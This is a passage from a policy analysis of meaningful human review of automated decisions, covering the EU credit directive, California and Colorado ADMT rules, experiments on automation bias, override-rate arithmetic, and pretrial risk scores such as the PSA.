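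The directive's right may also prove weak in practice. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, welcomes the safeguards but doubts how effective they will be for consumers. The right has applied for only two weeks, so there are no useful figures yet on how many people ask for a review or how many then get the loan. A lender that confirmed every refusal on review would comply with the wording of Article 18, and apart from receiving a better explanation, the borrower would be in much the same position as an American applicant.

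The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows American lenders to reconsider a refusal, and many do when a customer telephones, but it does not require them to. Any right to human review has to come from other rules, which legislators and regulators in California and Colorado have begun to write.

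## California and Colorado write definitions of human review

From 1 January 2027, companies in California and Colorado will have to comply with new rules on what both states call automated decision-making technology (ADMT). In California, the rules don't apply if a company involves a person enough in the decision. Colorado defines "meaningful human review" as something people can request after a decision has gone against them. A company may have to provide that review even if a careful employee has already checked the decision.

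### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the state's rules as regulations under its consumer privacy act. They cover a tool that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it. Substantial replacement means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Section 7001(e) defines that involvement, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, sets out its three parts:

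- the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the tool's output;
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- she has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

European regulators ask for much the same things, but mostly in guidance, whereas California has put them in a binding regulation. California's second condition is the most demanding because it concerns what the reviewer does with each case. A bank employee with full authority and training fails it if she approves refusals without analysing them, or if she studies only the score when the file contains other relevant information. The test sets no minimum review time, and it is unclear whether she must look for information outside the file, such as the borrower's new job.

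An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, so a lender whose underwriter gave a score a lot of weight would have had to follow the rules even if she had read the whole file. The agency dropped that wording, and a Californian lender now has the same reason to add a reviewer as a European lender has under Article 22 of the GDPR. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each refusal should not be enough to take the lender outside the rules, since she can hardly analyse anything in that time. But a refused applicant will struggle to find out how long she spent, because a lender that considers itself outside the rules will not send the required notices.

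### An opt-out or an appeal

A business covered by California's rules must tell people about the tool by the time it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must explain, among other things, what type of output the tool produces, what part a person plays in the decision and how the business will make the decision for someone who opts out.

People can then opt out, and the business must decide their cases by another process. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Many lenders will probably prefer the appeal, because only rejected applicants have a reason to use it, whereas an opt-out requires a second process for anyone who asks, including people the tool would have accepted. The appeal also has an advantage for borrowers, who know by then that they need it, but the refusal has already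 taken effect.

A business does not have to offer an opt-out or appeal for an admission, acceptance or hiring decision if it uses the tool solely to assess the person's ability to perform and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The business will presumably be the first to judge whether its tool works. In the British recruitment study, managers glanced at low-scoring candidates and rejected them. In California those rejections would probably count as automated decisions, but the candidates might still have no right to a human reviewer.

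The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. They apply only to for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The rules usually won't cover a landlord with 40 flats who buys a tenant-screening tool.

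### What triggers Colorado's law

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The department, headed by the state's attorney general, is responsible for the detailed rules.

Colorado's new Act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, imposes duties on a company when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The test does not mention human involvement, and the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner concludes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that there is "no categorical human-review exception". Colorado's trigger therefore resembles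 the one California abandoned and may be wider, since a factor can be more than trivial without being "key".

Much depends on what the Act means by "de minimis", or trivial. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the department asked the public in August 2026 to choose between two readings. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if it is trifling, trivial or incidental. The second would exempt any factor that is not substantial. If a tool's score made up a fifth of a job applicant's total and interviews made up the rest, the employer would have duties to the applicant under the first reading. Under the second, the employer could argue that it was exempt because the interviews mattered far more.

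The two readings would also have given companies different incentives. Under the narrower exemption, a company could prove its independence by showing that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgment before she saw the output, a practice that the Dutch data protection authority recommends for testing reviewers. The wider exemption depended on whether she had analysed other substantial information, understood the subject and had authority to decide, which is close to California's test. A company could therefore have escaped the law by using a capable reviewer.

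Both versions presumed that the tool's output had mattered if it was a score, ranking or similar output about the individual, the decision-maker saw it or received information that the tool had screened, and the decision matched it. The company then had to show that the output had not mattered. Unlike the first Amsterdam ruling on Uber, this presumption put the burden of proof on the company, which had the evidence.

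Some participants at the department's public hearing on 26 October objected to this because a tool and an independent reviewer may reach the same result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). But an employer can prepare for that by having managers write down their view before seeing the ranking, while a rejected applicant has no comparable way to prove that a manager deferred to it.

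The department's revised draft of 6 October used a standard closer to California's but kept a rebuttable presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives an example that shows the presumption was still strong. If a tool scored employees for promotion, the draft presumed that it influenced the decision even if the manager had interviewed all of them and read their files.

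The department adopted final rules on 19 November. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes in *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) that, under these rules, an output may count as a material influence if the decision-maker reviews it, if the company uses it to filter or narrow the information she considers, or if nobody is meaningfully involved. The table compares the two states for a rejected job applicant.

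| How the employer decides | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects the applicant and nobody looks | Covered | Covered |
| A manager approves the rejection by reflex | Covered, if someone can show it | Covered |
| A manager analyses the ranking and the file, and agrees with the ranking | Not covered | Probably covered, unless the employer proves that the ranking did not matter |
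| A manager records her decision, then sees a ranking that agrees | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Software only summarises the application for the manager | Probably not covered | Not covered, if the summary contains no score or other inference |

### Decisions and tools that Colorado leaves out

The 2026 Act drops legal services from the 2024 Act's list of covered subjects. The seven that remain are education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. California's list also omits legal services.

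The omission creates an odd difference between the duties of organisations that do similar work. Colorado's Act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. In one of the department's August examples, an organisation uses a tool to decide who gets a grant towards the fees for buying a home, and it must explain a refusal. If it used a similar tool to decide who gets a lawyer for an eviction hearing, a tenant it turned away would have no right to an explanation unless she could show that the lawyer was a public benefit.

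The Act also excludes low-stakes or routine decisions, such as administrative routing and "customer service triage," but only if the process does not materially influence who is eligible for a covered service or gets access to it. The exclusion applies to software that sends a tenant's repair request to the right department, but probably not to software that moves some rental applications to the bottom of the pile, even if the landlord calls it triage.

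Another exclusion covers tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. But a summary can determine the outcome of a case by what it omits. If a language model condenses a tenant's file and leaves out that an investigation cleared him, the manager who reads the summary will see only the accusation. The department's notice offers some protection because it defines an "inference" to include any opinion or characterisation. A tool could therefore lose the exclusion if its summary described the tenant as unreliable, but it would probably keep the exclusion if the summary only omitted a fact.

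The Amsterdam drivers would have had trouble relying on Colorado's Act. It covers work only if the work creates, or may create, an employment relationship, so it offers little to drivers who are independent contractors. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, which was Uber's reason for closing the accounts.

The Act lists essential government services, but the department's cover letter to the October draft says the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The letter encourages those governments to comply voluntarily. A judge who consults a risk score before deciding on bail therefore has no duties under the Act, which also does not list detention.

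### Colorado's definition of a meaningful review

When a covered decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. A lender can do this in its federal credit notice if it adds the information Colorado requires. The person can then ask how to correct her data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

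She can correct a wrong fact, but she has no right to have opinions, predictions or scores corrected. If the facts are right but the result seems absurd, the review is her only way to challenge the score under the Act.

The company must designate a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must also meet four conditions:

- she considers relevant, available primary evidence;
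- she has training for the review;
- she does not default to the system's output;
- she has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

The requirement for *primary evidence* addresses the main weakness of sham reviews, which is that the reviewer sees little except the score. The Act does not define the term, but a rent ledger or a payslip would surely count. The word "available" limits the duty, so a company could argue that it need not look beyond its own files and whatever the person sends.

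The *information about the tool* has to come largely from its developer. From January, developers must tell the companies that use their tools about known limitations and unsuitable uses, and supply instructions for meaningful human review where applicable. They can withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. A reviewer will therefore often depend on the developer's own description of the tool's possible flaws, which is useful but not impartial.

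*Not defaulting to the output* is the hardest condition to check because the other conditions leave evidence, such as a training certificate, a job description or a record that someone opened a file. Counting overrides is not enough to show whether a reviewer meets this condition.

### Who reviews, and how

The Act leaves the practical details to rules. The department's first draft, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* of 11 August 2026, covered human review in Rule 7.7. The department has since revised the draft and adopted a final version, so parts of the draft Rule 7.7 may not be law. It still shows what the department first thought a meaningful review required.

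Rule 7.7 required an independent reviewer whenever feasible. The qualification was necessary because a landlord with one employee has nobody independent to ask. The reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Upper management could not steer the reviewer, and the company had to protect them from retaliation. The EU's consumer credit directive, by contrast, does not prevent an underwriter from reviewing a credit application she refused.

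The reviewer's knowledge of the subject had to match the seriousness of the outcome. She also needed training in accurate and objective decision-making, in the information the tool considers, and in the subject, so that she could tell whether further evidence would be worth reading.

Under the draft, ADMT "may not assist" in the review, but the same rule allowed a review to consist of repairing the tool and running the decision again. The department presumably meant that a tool should not judge a challenge to its own output. The ban also would not have stopped the reviewer from reading an AI summary of the tenant's evidence, because the Act does not count software that only summarises as ADMT.

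A review was meaningful only if it "could change the Adverse Outcome". The reviewer had to read the request, consider the person's circumstances and choose the kind of review that might change the outcome. If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, she could have it corrected and repeat the decision. If the tool had considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, or if the case was unusual, she would probably have to examine the person's additional evidence.

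This definition of review is more practical than most, because it starts from what might have gone wrong. But it gives the reviewer a lot of power over what she checks. If she mistakes missing information for a malfunction, she will test the software, find nothing wrong and never open the tenant's letter.

The draft also set out a timetable and the records to keep:

- The company had to confirm receipt of the request within 10 days, and finish the review and reply within 45.
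- Where possible, it had to suspend the adverse outcome during the review.
- The reply had to state the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons, which had to be specific to the evidence.
- The company had to keep a record of who the reviewer was, her authority and training, the evidence available to her, her decision and a written justification, with timestamps.

The suspension could matter more to a tenant than any other part of the rule, because he would stay in his home until someone had considered his case. It would help a job applicant much less, since an employer is unlikely to hold a vacancy open for 45 days. Timestamps would show an inspector that a reviewer had completed, for example, 60 reviews in an afternoon, but would not record her reasoning.

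### How much review is commercially reasonable

A company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the August draft listed seven factors for judging this. They were the type of review, how much harm the outcome did, whether it was reversible, how much examining the primary evidence would add, the company's size and capacity, the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified reviewers were available. No single factor was decisive, and the company had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable.

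If the outcome was "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. The company could rebut the presumption only by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

Companies could abuse that last defence. It makes sense if, say, a grant programme has an income limit that no reviewer may waive and the applicant's income is undisputed. But in most cases a company cannot know that someone's evidence would make no difference until a person has read it, and by then much of the review is done.

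### The lease and the store card

In one of the draft's examples, a property company uses a tool to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income residents. The tool predicts that one tenant is unlikely to pay, and the company decides not to renew his lease. He asks for the data and finds that it lists violations of his rental agreement but not that investigations had cleared him of some. He requests a review and sends the evidence.

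Checking the software would not supply the missing facts, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence herself. The department treated the loss of the lease as the denial of a basic human need, so it presumed that the review was reasonable. It did not discuss whether the loss was irreversible, which suggests that it reads the presumption generously, at least for housing.

In the department's next version of the example, the data are correct and show a tenant with no violations who has always paid in full and on time, but the tool still rates him as unlikely to pay. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and decides to have the tool audited. If the audit finds a fault, the company can correct the tool and repeat the decision. If it cannot correct the tool effectively, the reviewer must assess the tenant's evidence afresh.

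In the other example, a customer applies for a store credit card at a shop's checkout, a tool refuses her, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the tool worked, sees that the customer's credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal. According to the draft, the reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence "because the ADMT functioned as expected".

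So a company could meet its duty of meaningful human review by testing its own software. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence and not to default to the output. The department could reply that the credit score was the evidence, since the tool received it and did not produce it. But then the reviewer has only compared the score with the threshold, and nobody has considered whether the score was right or whether the threshold made sense for this customer.

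There are still reasons to accept the result. A store card matters much less than a home, and the customer in the example doesn't appear to have given a reason for her request or sent any evidence. Paying reviewers to do a full credit assessment for every refused store card would cost more than many of the cards are worth.

The review consumers get depends heavily on what they send. The refused borrower whose letter lists "time in current job" would do badly if she only ticked a box asking for a review. If she explained that her contract had become permanent and attached it, she could argue that the tool lacked important information, and the reviewer would probably have to read the contract. People used to dealing with institutions will manage this more easily.

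The store-card reasoning could also undermine the second lease example. The department did not say what should happen if the audit shows that the tool worked as designed and still rated an exemplary tenant as a bad risk. If "functioned as expected" is enough to uphold the decision, he loses his home after only a technical check. He could argue that the tool must have considered the wrong factors or that his case was atypical, and other parts of Rule 7.7 suggest that either argument should lead to a review of his evidence. If the final rule does not resolve this, the company's own reviewer would decide the hardest cases.

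### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The department had promised a revised draft by 23 September and published it on 6 October, after reading more than 60 comments. The revision changed the standards for reviewers, who could come from inside or outside the company. It also required companies to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected a person's data.

At the hearing on 26 October, participants disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changed the outcome. The August draft had prompted the dispute by stating that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reversal is decent evidence that somebody looked at the case, but if companies thought the attorney general was counting reversals, they would have a reason to reverse a few easy cases for show. Independence and quality are the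 better standard, although they are harder for an inspector to measure.

Business groups mostly wanted more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. He also objected that the department had not estimated compliance costs, which is a fair point because the rule depends on what is commercially reasonable. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called for jointly with two other organisations.

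The adopted rules kept some of the August draft's approach to review. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors for commercial reasonableness still include harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must still support its decision with specific evidence. The summary omits the independent reviewer, the ban on automated help, the 45-day limit, the presumption for basic human needs and the store card, so the August text is not a reliable guide to current requirements on those points.

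The rules become final 20 days after publication, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted, until about 17 December, to ask a federal court to block the Act. Under an order in that case, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on the request. If xAI makes the request, the court would have to rule by 18 December for enforcement to begin on 1 January.

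Consumers cannot sue under the Act, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. He has told businesses that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the Act's first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. Unless that funding grows, a company that tests its software and calls the result a meaningful human review has little reason to expect an inspection.

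## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a tool's errors

The European, British and American definitions of human review all assume that a person with enough authority, information and time will notice when a tool is wrong. Experimenters can test this by deciding in advance which outputs are wrong or biased and then seeing how many people object.

### Hiring and lending with a biased tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with hiring and lending professionals. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran it in Italy and Germany.

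The team first needed applicants whose performance it already knew. In February 2023 it had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, then play a game in which each received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to send back. The addition task represented doing a job and the money returned represented repaying a loan.

The team then trained two kinds of tool on the results. The "fair" kind predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality. It was more accurate (about 92% against 85%), but it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

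That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair tool's recommendations and 477 saw the generic tool's. The team warned the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate. It paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

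Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory tool as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither closely. Even when a tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either tool, but those with a tool earned no more than those without.

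The tool's bias affected the professionals' decisions even though they often ignored it. Without a tool, they favoured women and Germans. The fair tool removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. With the generic tool, they discriminated against women and Italians. A biased tool pushes in the same direction in every pair, so even a weak influence adds up over several thousand choices.

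Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed aversion to algorithms, not automation bias, and overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences. The claim about preferences is weaker than it sounds, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool.

The experiment also tested a limited kind of review, because the team deliberately gave the professionals only the kinds of information that the generic tool used. Nobody could telephone an applicant or open a payslip, whereas California and Colorado both expect a reviewer to consider other relevant evidence if there is any. The result casts doubt on review by a bank employee who only rereads a score and the figures behind it, but it is much weaker evidence about review by an underwriter who discovers that the borrower's new job is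 a six-month contract.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions turned out.

### When people follow the tool closely

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed a tool's recommendations much more closely. They gave 528 Americans, recruited online, four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers invented the tool's recommendations, but they based the more moderate levels of racial bias on how three language models ranked such résumés.

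Without a tool's recommendations, participants choosing for high-status jobs picked mostly White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the tool recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from the tool's. Even participants who rated the advice as poor largely followed it, so asking reviewers whether they trust a tool doesn't reliably show whether it influences them.

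The four qualified résumés were about equally good, so no single shortlist was wrong. The discrimination showed only across many shortlists, so an inspector who read one participant's file would have found nothing to object to. The equal résumés may also partly explain the difference from the Joint Research Centre's result, because they made the recommendation an easy tie-breaker. Another possible reason is that Wilson and colleagues did not pay people for choosing well.

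Professional experience seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine had similar conditions, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Online workers who are paid per task have little reason to study a recommendation carefully.

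A tool's errors can mislead experts too. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

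The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many offices create the same obstacle by letting reviewers approve a decision with one click but requiring them to fill in a form to override it.

### Deciding first, giving reasons and showing error rates

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a tool's output. For example, the software might withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view. In an experiment with 199 people, three such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did (Buçinca et al., 2021, *To Trust or to Think*). The designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

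*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people reject more correct advice, which can cancel the gain. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a task close to decisions about liberty.

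Regulators who ask reviewers to decide some cases before seeing the tool's output have a sound way to measure its influence, but the evidence that this improves decisions is mixed.

There is less direct support for the written reasons that Colorado's August draft required. The closest test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which 214 people reviewed a generative AI's plan for a piece of writing. A design called Assumptions, which directed them to the argument behind the plan, reduced overreliance most without making the task more taxing, though participants thought a different design was more helpful. But examining an argument is different from writing one, and a reviewer can write a justification after she has accepted the output. Requiring reasons only for overrides probably makes matters worse, because it makes disagreeing harder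 than agreeing.

Reviewers cannot safely rely on a tool's own explanations to catch its errors. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

Telling people how often a tool fails looks more promising. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students use a biased tool to judge whether dark or light cells predominated in fictitious tissue samples. The researchers told some students the tool was wrong 20% of the time, told others it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but the students told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and carried less of the tool's bias into a later round without the tool.

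In another of their experiments, people who had the tool and a general warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without help. The task was easy enough to do alone that the tool could mostly do harm, and it might do better on a harder task. A reviewer also cannot tell from an average error rate which file to doubt. For that, software would have to show its uncertainty in each case, which these experiments did not test.

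### Ben Green's two claims

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to its reviewer instead of fixing the tool or asking whether it should use one.

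Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then need public approval before adopting the tool.

Green's "unable" is too strong as a general claim. Experts on familiar tasks do better than online volunteers, and a plain warning improves results. But Green could answer that few government reviewers work in good conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. His claim describes ordinary offices better than it describes human ability.

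Most of these experiments measure whether people spot a bad recommendation using the information on the screen. But the tenant whom investigators had cleared, and the driver who took a detour because the road was closed, needed a reviewer to consider a fact the tool never had. People may be poor at checking a tool's judgement and still be quite capable of reading a letter that explains such a fact. An agency could meet all of Green's conditions and still need someone to consider these letters.

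His claim about legitimacy is most persuasive where an organization gains a legal advantage just by having a reviewer, as it does under the threshold test in Article 22 of the GDPR. The claim is less persuasive for the EU's consumer credit directive, under which a lender gains nothing by adding a person before refusing credit.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and to disregard, reverse or stop it. The provider, the company that develops the system, must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

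According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), this year's amendment softened the general duty to teach staff about AI but kept the stricter competence and training requirements that Article 26(2) places on organisations using high-risk systems.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The people whom Vicente and Matute warned were presumably aware of the risk, and they still did worse than people with no tool. Article 14 of the AI Act will also be difficult to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that nobody can show that bias distorted a decision without knowing what the right decision was. Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, so the provider and the user of a hiring tool may disagree about which outcome is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable proof.

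The European Union's amending regulation postpones the duty's start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include creditworthiness, recruitment, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

Many older tools will remain exempt for longer. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and this condition applies to the type and model, not the individual copy. A lender could therefore buy a scoring tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 14 if the developer sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule.

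### Why an override rate proves little

Counting overrides cannot tell careful reviewers from careless ones, and a little arithmetic shows why.

Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 of 100 cases right. Two reviewers each override ten of its decisions, so both have an override rate of 10%. The first picks cases at random and, on average, corrects one error and reverses nine correct decisions, which leaves 82 right. The second reviews carefully, correcting eight errors and reversing two correct decisions, which leaves 96 right.

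| Reviewer | Tool's errors corrected (of 10) | Correct outputs spoiled (of 90) | Decisions right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides ten at random | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| Overrides ten, half of them correctly | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Overrides ten, eight of them correctly | 8 | 2 | 96 |
| Overrides fourteen, ten of them correctly | 10 | 4 | 96 |

A reviewer improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are correct. The last two rows show that different override rates can produce the same accuracy. With a very good tool, a target for overrides would lower accuracy. If the tool were right in 99 cases out of 100, a reviewer who had to override ten could leave at most 91 right. Colorado's August draft has the same weakness where it suggests that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review, since nine of the random reviewer's ten reversals were mistakes.

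The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against the tool very often, and they earned no more than colleagues who had no tool.

### Planted errors, blind decisions and outcomes

An inspector needs the figures in the middle columns of the table, and an organisation can estimate them by planting errors, which the EDPS checklist already includes. It must also count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted error. The careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects about 2% of the correct outputs. For the random reviewer both figures are 10%, so her overrides are unrelated to whether the tool is right.

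Planting errors also avoids part of the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. It works for mistakes of fact, such as another person's debt in a borrower's file, but it cannot settle what counts as a fair shortlist. The planted errors should be about as rare as the tool's real ones, because reviewers who see three bad suggestions in every ten will soon become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work.

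Blind re-decision, in which a second person decides a random sample of the same files without seeing the tool's output, suits questions of judgement better. If the original reviewers agreed with the tool in 95 cases out of 100 and the second person agrees in only 80, the output probably influenced the reviewers. Somebody then has to examine the 15 or more disputed files, because the tool may have improved the reviewers' decisions. Vicente and Matute's results suggest choosing a second person who has never worked with the tool, since the students they tested kept making a tool's mistakes after they stopped using it.

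Neither test shows what happened to the people affected. To find out, an organisation has to follow outcomes, ideally with a comparison group. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a good model, a field trial in child protection that randomly assigned households to two groups. Social workers handled both groups in nearly the same way but saw an algorithm's risk scores for only one, so the researchers could compare decisions and what later happened to the children. Households kept their assignment if they were reported again. An earlier trial had randomised by team and day, so families who were reported again were more likely to end up in the group with scores.

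Comparing decisions made with and without a score measures what the score adds to a person's judgement. To measure what the person adds to the score, a trial would also need a group of cases that the tool decided alone, and few agencies could justify that for children or prisoners. Bail researchers can partly measure this without such a group, because many judges see a risk score and depart from it in some cases, and court records show whether the people they released returned to court.

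## Pretrial risk scores and the judge's bail decision

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge or court commissioner soon decides whether he can go home until his trial, and on what conditions. In many places the file includes a score that estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In principle, few people are better placed to review such a score than a judge, who is a legal expert, has no manager and can ignore the score.

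### Nine facts and three estimates

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the main tools for scoring pretrial risk. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the PSA, publishes the whole formula, which is a table of points that anyone could add up on paper. Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), however, courts must use software to avoid human error.

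The tool uses nine facts, all of them about age, the current charge and the person's criminal record. Staff can take them from existing databases without interviewing anyone. The points produce three results:

- a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court (FTA);
- a score from 1 to 6 for a new criminal arrest before trial (NCA);
- a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest (NVCA).

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for stealing a bicycle. He has an earlier theft charge still pending and one misdemeanor conviction, for which he paid a fine. Last year he missed a hearing because he was at the hospital with his daughter, and the court issued a warrant. The table applies the weights in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count towards that result.

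| Factor | His answer | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent (extra point if aged 20 or younger) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
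| Missed court in the past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

Small facts change these results considerably. On his 23rd birthday he would lose two NCA points, and his NCA score would drop from 5 to 4. If prosecutors had dropped the pending charge last week and the database had not been updated, correcting the entry would lower the NCA score from 5 to 3. A judge or defence lawyer has a fair chance of noticing that mistake, because APPR requires the report to list the answers to all nine factors as well as the scores.

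The hospital visit is harder to take into account because the tool records that the defendant missed a hearing but has no field for the reason. The judge can learn the reason only from the defendant or his lawyer. If the judge disregarded the missed hearing, both scores would fall by one.

### How a county turns scores into conditions

The PSA does not recommend anything by itself. Each county draws up its own table, which APPR calls a Release Conditions Matrix. One part matches every combination of the two scores to a release level, and the other lists the conditions for each level.

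In Multnomah County, Oregon, the levels range from release without conditions, through phone calls every month or every two weeks, to weekly calls with a possible monthly meeting. Dane County, Wisconsin, used a formula that recommended either a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. The same two scores could therefore lead to a few phone calls in one county and to bail the defendant cannot afford in the other. The consequence that matters most to the defendant is a policy choice by local officials, which data about past defendants cannot validate.

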